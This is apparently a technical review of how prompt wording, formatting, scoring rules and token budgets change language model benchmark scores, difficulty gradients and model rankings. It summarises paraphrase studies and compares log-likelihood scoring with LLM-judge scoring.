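# Prompt sensitivity in AI model evaluations, and whether difficulty gradients carry over between model families

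## What a score from one prompt measures, and what a difficulty gradient is

Researchers measure what a language model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Many published results report the share of questions a model answered correctly when each was asked in only one wording. But a model's answers depend on the wording, even when the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its results change under such rewording or reformatting. Many evaluations also sort their tasks from easy to hard and report how the success rate falls as difficulty rises. People use that decline to guess how the model, or its successor, will perform on harder tasks, assuming that the decline would look much the same under another wording and in another developer's models.

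### How a benchmark produces a number

In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, to show how the parts of a benchmark are related. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task that stands in for it is answering short word problems, and the metric that scores the task is an exact match with the stored answer.

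Running the benchmark takes a few more pieces. Each problem is an item. The evaluator's software drops the item into a prompt template, a fixed text that tells the model what to do and often how to set out its answer. The model writes a reply, which may include its working. An extraction rule finds the answer in the reply, a scoring rule marks it 1 or 0, and the evaluator averages the marks. For n items x₁ to xₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ:

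score = (1/n) · Σ s(M(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here T is the template, M(…) is the model's reply to the filled-in template, and s covers both extraction and scoring. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed use exact matching for at least part of the scoring. When no mechanical rule can determine whether an answer is right, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's replies.

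"Model M scores 70%" names only one of the variables that determine the score. The full claim also specifies the items, the template, the scoring rule and the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on one task (a token is a word or a piece of one). For tasks that need many actions, such as repairing a piece of software, it also specifies the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops.

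*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, goes through these settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four public code libraries run this benchmark with four different templates. One ends by asking for a chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out step by step before its answer. Another asks for step-by-step thinking and for the answer letter alone on the last line. A third keeps the last-line rule but drops the step-by-step request. The fourth, OpenAI's template for its gpt-oss models, asks only for a letter as the final answer. The libraries also differ in default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

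When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same set-up, and a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that wording mattered for this model on this benchmark. The scaffold mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where switching it changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

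Much larger swings are possible. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and varied only the cap on reply length. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The cap cut off every reply at 8 tokens and 59.2% of replies at 256. The 256-token score is more troubling because it looks like an ordinary mediocre result, whereas nobody would report the 8-token score as a measure of mathematical ability. Verma also scored one fixed set of replies using different rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

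These results are for one model under settings chosen to expose a fault. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, gives a better idea of the effect of an ordinary configuration change. It reran eleven models with a matched token budget and accessed five of them by a different route. Ten models' scores changed by at most 4.2 points, some up and some down, and the eleventh's changed by 10.59.

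### One wording as a sample of many

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for the population. The same reasoning applies to prompt templates. An evaluator who uses one template has sampled one wording from many possible ones, and a standard error computed over items does not account for variation between wordings.

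Common practice mostly ignores this. Frameworks such as Stanford's HELM typically run every model under a single static prompt (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*). Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend including variations of the same question, which exams for humans rarely do.

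Using a single prompt treats all models alike, but a template may suit one model better than another, and the score then reflects that fit as well as ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, bases the choice of prompt on the purpose of the evaluation. To compare how models respond to a given prompt, evaluators should use the same prompts and settings for every model. To find out what a model is capable of, they should look for conditions that bring out its best performance. This search, along with everything else an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, is called elicitation. In both cases, evaluators should score every model the same way and record the prompt template, scoring configuration, model version and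 provider with the score.

### Putting tasks in order of difficulty

A single average does not show where the failures are. To see that, evaluators choose a difficulty measure, which is a quantity that orders tasks from easy to hard, and plot success against it. The difficulty gradient is how success changes as the difficulty measure rises.

Human judgement, the obvious source for such a measure, can be a poor guide to how hard questions are for models. GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled their questions by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. When NIST estimated how hard each question was for 22 language models, the three groups had nearly the same median difficulty. NIST leaves open whether different questions are hard for humans and for models, or whether the labels don't reflect difficulty well even for humans.

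Measured human performance avoids the second problem. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses nationwide error rates on the mathematics paper of South Korea's university entrance exam. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, uses the time skilled people need to finish a task. Human and machine difficulty can still differ. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on items that more humans had solved, but that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which none of the three human judgments was correct.

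For puzzles with a known solution, evaluators can measure difficulty by counting the steps the solution requires. They can also use models to measure difficulty. *Think Fast* (2026) samples eight solutions per problem from a reference model and uses the number of reasoning tokens in the shortest correct one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the shortest stretch of reasoning that gets a given model to the right answer, and stresses that this quantity depends on the model. Counting how many other models fail an item is simpler still, but it can't distinguish among the hardest items. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research, all five models failed the same 244 of the 423 questions, so the count rates more than half the benchmark as equally difficult.

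Difficulty estimated from models predicts those models' failures well, almost by construction, but may be of little use for predicting a new model's. Difficulty estimated from people doesn't depend on any model, so it is a fairer test of whether a gradient carries over, though it may correspond only loosely to difficulty for models.

### The logistic curve

Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line is a poor description of a gradient over a wide range. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

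P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·d)))

Here d is difficulty, a sets the level and b the slope. Raising a lifts success at every difficulty. Raising b makes success fall faster as tasks get harder. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b·d

The model succeeds half the time where a − b·d is zero, that is, at d = a/b. METR's paper fits this curve separately to each model, with the logarithm of human time as d, and the time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". (Item response theory, a related method from educational testing, estimates the difficulties from the test results instead of taking them from outside.)

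In this notation, whether a gradient carries over from one model to another depends on b. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks. On eleven of twelve measures, a version with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than a version with separate slopes. This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, because a shared slope can predict better just by being easier to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, so the straight line in log-odds is an approximation.

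### Level shifts, slope changes and reversals

Suppose an evaluator gives one model the same easy, medium and hard items in three wordings, with these invented results:

| Wording | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Easy-to-hard gap, points | Easy-to-hard gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 40 | 2.20 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40 | 1.79 |
| C | 88% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 68 | 3.38 |

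Switching from wording A to wording B lowers the model's score by 10 points at every difficulty. This is a level shift, which leaves the gradient unchanged in percentage points. Switching from A to C lowers the score by 2 points on easy items, 10 on medium ones and 30 on hard ones. This is a slope change, because the gradient is different. The averages barely show this difference, since B and C are only 4 points apart overall. But someone who had seen only the results from C would think the model close to useless on hard items, and someone who had seen only those from B would not.

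The last column complicates the comparison of A with B. On easy items the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 under A and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 under B. On hard items they are 0 under A and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 under B. The easy-to-hard gap is therefore 2.20 for A and 1.79 for B, so a logistic fit would give B the flatter slope, even though the difference between A and B is a pure level shift in percentage points. Conversely, if a rewording lowered A's log-odds by 0.81 at every difficulty level, matching the difference between A and B on easy items, the scores would fall to about 80%, 51% and 31%. The drop in percentage points would then be nearly twice as large on medium and hard items as on easy ones.

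Psychologists met this problem long ago in experiments on memory. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which two influences have additive effects on the strength of a memory but appear to interact when the experimenter converts strength into the probability of recall. Percentage points show how many more tasks will fail, while log-odds allow for the lack of room near 0% and 100%, and neither scale is the correct one. Anyone who claims that a gradient got steeper or flatter therefore has to specify the scale. The change from A to C is a steepening on both.

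Changes of order hold up better than differences in slope when scores are rescaled. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* sets out the general rule that if two lines on a graph do not cross, some stretching of the scale can remove the difference in their slopes, but no order-preserving stretch can undo a crossing. A ranking reversal occurs when two models, or two tasks, swap places because the evaluation conditions changed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports one. When the evaluator read off which answer option the model rated most probable, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 59.2%. When the models had to write out an answer, Gemma-4 fell to 45.7% and Qwen3.6 rose to 85.9%. Changing the token budget can also reverse rankings. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested four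 models at seven budgets, and the best model changed with the budget on all three benchmarks.

With many models or tasks, researchers summarise the agreement between two orderings in a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both orderings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If two orderings of four models differ only in that the top two are swapped, five of the six pairs agree, so Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. Both ignore the size of the differences between scores. Wordings A and C have a rank correlation of 1 because easy, medium and hard items come in the same order under both, although success on hard items is 50% under A and 20% under C.

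One question is whether a result (a score, a ranking or a gradient) stays the same when the prompt or scaffold changes. Another is whether a gradient stays the same across model families, meaning models from different developers with different architectures, data or training methods. A gradient might be stable across fifteen rewordings in one family and look quite different in another. An evaluation with one wording and one model cannot answer either question. The evaluator has to test several models on the same items in several wordings, and can then use variance decomposition to estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from each source, such as the wording or the model.

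## Paraphrased instructions: 6.5 million answers from 20 models

### Formatting alone

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the format of each prompt (colons, spacing, line breaks, capital letters and the style of list numbering) and kept the instruction and worked examples fixed. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On a task about stereotypes in short passages, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

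In an extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's scores on a single task differed by 76 points between the best and worst formats. With ten random formats per task, the median gap was 7.5 points. The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it can only grow as an evaluator tries more formats. Ten formats therefore understate it, and gaps from studies that tried different numbers of formats aren't comparable.

Testing hundreds of formats on every item takes a lot of computation. An evaluator also can't find the best and worst formats through a series of small improvements. In chains of three formats, each a single edit away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily only about a third of the time, as it would in a random order. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote FormatSpread, a search program that uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the true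 accuracy, based on the answers so far. It draws one random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get most of the testing, but a format with few results can still be chosen because its distribution is wide. Half of the testing goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true accuracy gap between the best and worst formats, compared with 4 points for a search that tested all formats equally.

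Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested changes in the wording of prompts rather than their formatting. It used 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten were the tasks on which models had scored lowest in LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Another 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which models had done worse than the average person, and 14 came from BIG-bench Lite, a broader sample of BIG-bench tasks. Sixteen open models, with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, produced the 6.5 million answers. The other four of the 20 models came from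 OpenAI and took a smaller test.

For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new instructions in three ways. The first was to rephrase the original. The second was to describe the task and then write instructions from that description. The third split this work into three separate requests, one of which used example inputs and outputs. An annotator then read all 5,044 generated instructions and removed those that were incoherent or no longer fitted the task, which left 4,395 (90% for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-bench Hard). A second annotator checked 375 instructions and agreed with the first more than 90% of the time.

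Models may have seen some common phrasings during training, which would give those phrasings an advantage. For BIG-bench Lite, Mizrahi and colleagues therefore used 7 to 12 instructions per task, written by people after the models were trained.

### What changed when the instruction changed

Each template went to the models with 100 sampled items. Mizrahi and colleagues then ranked the models under every template and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W. For m templates and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i gets across all templates, and R̄ the average of these sums. Then:

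W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If every template ranks the models identically, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are almost equal and W is close to 0. With hundreds of templates, W is nearly the same as the average Spearman correlation between two templates.

On the ten LMENTRY tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the model ranking under one template poorly predicted the ranking under another. Agreement was higher on BIG-bench Hard, where W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Mizrahi and colleagues tested only the eleven largest models on these tasks and added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt, which probably prevented some formatting errors. They scored these tasks by exact match, so some of the variation may come from the scoring rather than the models. Human-written instructions gave W values from 0.32 to 0.91,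 so machine paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

For 15 of the 25 tasks with generated instructions, at least one pair of templates produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. This result describes only the worst pair for each task, and a task with 150 templates has more than 11,000 pairs. W is a better summary of the risk of picking a template at random.

Absolute scores also changed with the wording, and the benchmark's original instructions favored some models over others. With those instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average across paraphrases on seven of the ten LMENTRY tasks. Flan-T5-XXL scored 3.8 standard deviations below its own average on one of the same tasks.

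In one of the paper's examples, two instructions differ by a single word. Flan-T5-large scored 0.46 when asked to write a word "without the letter" specified, and 0.12 when asked to write one "without using the letter". These scores are probably based on few items. The accuracies listed for this task all fit multiples of 1/26, as they would if each model had one attempt per letter of the alphabet. In that case, the drop was from 12 correct answers to 3, and Mizrahi and colleagues chose this pair because the difference was large.

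Their averages over all template pairs that differ by the same edit are more informative. Adding "using" lowered Flan-T5-large by 25 points on average and raised Falcon-7B by 42, while twelve of the other fourteen models moved by 7 points or less. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model from the same family, by 46. Rewording reverses rankings because the same edit affects models differently. If an edit only made the task harder, all the models would drop together and keep their order.

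The OpenAI models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo, were sensitive too. In 72.5% of cases they did better with the original instruction than on average across paraphrases.

### Best, average and combined performance

If the result depends on the template, an evaluator with many templates has to decide how to combine the scores. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that this depends on who will use the result, and they define three measures:

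- MaxP is the model's score on its best template. It serves a developer who is building one application and can choose a fixed instruction for it. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so they advise checking the chosen template on new items.
- AvgP is the mean score over all templates. They want developers of language models to report it as standard when they present a new model.
- CPS, the combined performance score, is MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)). It is for someone choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot, where the model has to be good and also has to cope with wordings nobody has tuned.

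On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B, which is built on Meta's LLaMA, tied for first on MaxP at 0.74 but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Across LMENTRY, the LLaMA-based models in the study matched those built on Google's older T5 when each had its best instruction. Their averages tended to be lower because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer the T5-based models if users write their own instructions, but little reason to prefer either group if they can tune the instruction themselves.

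CPS penalises the gap between a model's best and average scores, so a model can get a lower CPS by doing better on its best template. Falcon's CPS on the rhyming task is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. If its best score had been 0.60 with the same average, its CPS would have been 0.60 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.34. Reporting MaxP and AvgP separately avoids this problem.

Checking the paraphrases by hand made little difference to any of the three measures. Rankings from the unfiltered instructions had an average Kendall correlation of at least 0.948 with rankings from the filtered ones, excluding one LMENTRY task with an apparent scoring error. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can probably skip the manual check.

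### Larger and later collections

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, varied several features of the prompt at once. For 7,800 multiple-choice questions, they combined 13 instruction wordings with different answer labels, separators, option orders, and either zero or five worked examples. This gave more than 6,500 versions of each question, and they collected about 250 million answers from five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

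One of these models, OLMoE, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. This range is a bad measure of sensitivity to wording because some versions always put the correct option first and others always put it last. A model that tends to pick the first option would score near 100% when the correct option is first and near 0% when it is last, whatever the question. When Habba and colleagues isolated each feature by averaging over the others, the instruction wording alone changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points. Worked examples narrowed the range of scores, but it stayed above 20 points on the datasets they plotted.

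*DOVE* also found questions that a model answered correctly in every version, and others that it got wrong in every version. Wording didn't affect the model's accuracy on either group, so all the sensitivity came from the remaining questions. If a model always fails a benchmark's hardest questions and always answers the easiest correctly, rewording will change its accuracy only in the middle of the difficulty gradient. But this ordering is based on the models' own answers, so it doesn't show how rewording would affect accuracy along an independent measure of difficulty, such as human error rates.

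Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions and kept the instruction the same. GPT-4o mini wrote five new versions of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. The average model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 did worse, 5 stayed about the same and 1 improved. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

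Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the original questions, which would inflate the original scores. Their evidence is weak. Scores tended to drop for more models on older benchmarks, but the correlation covered only six benchmarks and was not significant. Faulty paraphrases could also lower scores, and nobody had checked the paraphrases by hand, whereas the annotators of *State of What Art?* rejected 10% to 16% of theirs. The prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments, which could change the question itself in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a text continues.

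### Why the studies disagree about rankings

| Study | What changed | Models | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues, LMENTRY | Instruction | 16 | W = 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench Hard | Instruction | 11 | W = 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Questions | 34 | Kendall above 0.9 |

W and Kendall's coefficient are on different scales, but the contrast with LMENTRY is too large for that to explain it.

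The ranking looks stable partly because the models' scores are far apart. Suppose a change of wording shifts each model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the other models. Two models that are 2 points apart will then swap places about a third of the time, and two that are 10 points apart will do so less than 1% of the time. The 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had average accuracies from 0.24, about what guessing gives, to 0.87. A ranking that spans this range will look stable even if an evaluator can't trust the order of the top four models, whose averages lay between 0.84 and 0.87.

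*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same thing within a single study. Making the prompt more or less specific typically changed a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Yet the average Kendall correlation between the rankings from different prompts was 0.68, and some models moved by up to 7 places, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found a correlation of 0.56 among 11 models after just shuffling the answer options.

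It also matters which part of the prompt changes. A new instruction applies to every item, so if a model misunderstands it, the whole score falls. When Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased questions, they built 1,000 tests, each with a randomly drawn version of every question, and ranked the models by their median score. Over thousands of questions, the paraphrases that help a model and those that hurt it mostly cancel out, leaving little except the general drop. Their ranking is closer to one based on AvgP than to one based on a single template.

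The same instruction affects different items differently. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models from two families and found that a template was rarely the best or the worst on all examples. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. These effects mostly cancel out in a long test but less so in a sample of 100 items, so rankings from short tests look less stable.

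Finally, the studies used models of different ages. *State of What Art?* used models from 2023 or earlier, some of them tiny, while the best in the 34-model study date from late 2024. Among models above 15 billion parameters in that study, the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relationship was reversed, because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording. Better models may well be more consistent, but age can't be the whole explanation, since Habba and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024 and still found that rankings depended on the prompt. None of these three studies tested a large commercial model of the current generation.

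## Whether the variation comes from the model or the scoring

When a model's score drops after a rewording, either the model got more answers wrong or the scoring rejected more correct ones. Suppose a model answers a share p of the items correctly, and the scoring accepts a share r of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Then:

observed score = p·r + (1 − p)·f

A rewording affects how well the model does the task if it changes p, but affects only the measurement if it changes just r or f. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from low and unstable r, because models gave correct answers in forms that the scoring didn't recognise.

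### How scoring rejects correct answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-likelihood scoring of a multiple-choice question uses these probabilities directly, and the model never writes an answer. In its simplest version it works like this:

1. The evaluator sends the question and the options, usually followed by a cue such as "Answer:".
2. The software reads off the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D, and ignores all other tokens.
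3. It treats the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer and compares it with the correct one.

This works well when the model is about to write an answer letter. But one template in *Flaw or Artifact?* requires the reply to begin "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all of its first-token probability on "I", leaving very little for the four letters. Which letter is most probable may then depend on something irrelevant, such as "A" being a common first word in English sentences. A model that would have written "I have chosen option C" can therefore have A recorded as its answer.

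Hugging Face's 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* examines why LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU on the company's leaderboard than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face found three codebases for the benchmark. The original one compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. EleutherAI's Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full text of each option. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 with the original code, 0.637 with HELM and 0.488 with the Harness. Falcon-40B scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, so it beat LLaMA-65B only under the Harness. The prompts also differed slightly between the codebases, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

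Matching rules for written answers cause a similar problem. The usual score for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, depends on word overlap. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and the score is:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision and recall are both 1/2, so a correct reply scores 0.5. Hua and colleagues' templates for this benchmark differ a lot in style. One presents the task as a game show, one as a legal deposition, and another includes the instruction "Whisper your reply". These differences could easily affect whether a model writes a number in digits or words.

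### The same models under two kinds of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks with 12 templates each, most of them paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Some multiple-choice templates labeled the options with letters and others with numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the LLM judge, and used the question, the reference answer and the model's reply to decide whether the reply matched the reference.

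The biggest difference was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options gives 0.25. Under the judge, Gemma-2 averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005. So with the worst template, log-likelihood scoring made a model that answers nine questions in ten correctly look as if it were guessing. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 under the judge. Twelve scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

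An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.141 under the usual scoring and 0.018 under the judge. This suggests that some of the sensitivity in studies of 2023 models also came from the scoring. Hua and colleagues did not rerun the tasks from *State of What Art?*, though, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between rankings in that paper would disappear under the judge.

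To measure the stability of rankings, they averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

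The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because only the four open models have both kinds of scores on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Commercial services often withhold the token probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs. Scoring with the judge made the open models' rankings more stable on all three benchmarks, but on GPQA-Diamond the correlation between rankings was still only 0.50. If two templates swapped the top two models and also the bottom two, the correlation would be 0.60, so the typical disagreement was slightly worse than that. The figures for all seven models are higher partly because the commercial models are stronger. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models averaged 0.94 to 0.96 under the judge and the open models 0.83 to 0.90, and rewording the prompt rarely reverses a gap between the two groups.

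On MATH, a set of competition problems, rankings were as stable under the usual scoring rule as under an LLM judge, so stable scoring doesn't require a judge. The rule extracts the final answer, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared log-likelihood scoring, which used token probabilities, with a judge that graded written replies, so both the scorer and the type of answer changed. They didn't test a simple rule that finds the chosen option in the written reply, which might have worked as well as the judge. In the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, the reversal between Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 also came from switching between probabilities and written answers, so that switch alone can have a large effect.

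### What human graders found

A judge that accepted almost everything would also produce stable scores. To rule this out, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, 10,800 judgments in total. They compared the students' majority verdicts with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

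Agreement between the judge and the students, measured by kappa, was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students' agreement with one another there was only slightly higher, at 0.69. The judge was therefore mostly right about which replies were correct.

On 73% of the questions, the students graded the model as either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was only 52%, so Gemma-2's success depended on the template for nearly half of these questions. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have little effect on correctness fits the average scores, but many answers to individual questions changed in ways that cancelled out. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. On hard questions, though, a model that is close to guessing will pick the right option under some templates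 by luck. Even with perfect scoring, an evaluator needs more than one wording to find out which questions a model can answer.

### A judge has a prompt too

Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got almost the same scores and rankings, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.020 when it graded its own replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers didn't test other wordings of the judge's instructions, though the judge is also a language model and may be sensitive to how its prompt is worded.

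*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much those instructions matter by giving 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge also received identical prompts twice. The study subtracted each judge's agreement across identical prompts from its agreement across wordings, so that random variation would not count as sensitivity.

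Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was only 3 to 6 points when they chose between two verdicts, as in checking a fact or picking the better of two responses. Coherence still showed the largest drop after Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, so the finer scale can't fully explain the difference. Vague criteria may matter more. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had a much easier task, deciding only whether a reply matched a reference answer.

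Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement. A faulty paraphrase can make either a judge or the model being tested look unstable.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether rewording a judge's prompt also changes which model ranks highest. For each kind of judging task, they took an existing prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives. Annotators rated how far pairs of these prompts asked for the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. In the ranking test, a single judge model scored answers from GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, with 100 samples per task under each of the five wordings. Subasic and colleagues averaged the results over three such sets.

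| Judging task | Average Kendall correlation | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |
| Quality of summaries, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
| Quality of responses, persona-based dialogue | 0.80 | 10% |
| Quality of responses, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Quality of responses, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. A Kendall correlation of 0.18 means two wordings put about 59% of model pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. On DailyDialog, the judge used a prompt from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, and the ranking never changed.

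This is surprising, because judging SQuAD v2 looks easier. The judge has a reference answer and marks correctness from 1 to 5, whereas with the MT-Bench prompt it marks general quality from 1 to 10 without a reference. Individual scores were indeed more consistent for correctness. In a larger experiment with five judge models, agreement between wordings (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters) was 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompt, compared with 0.89 when one wording was repeated unchanged.

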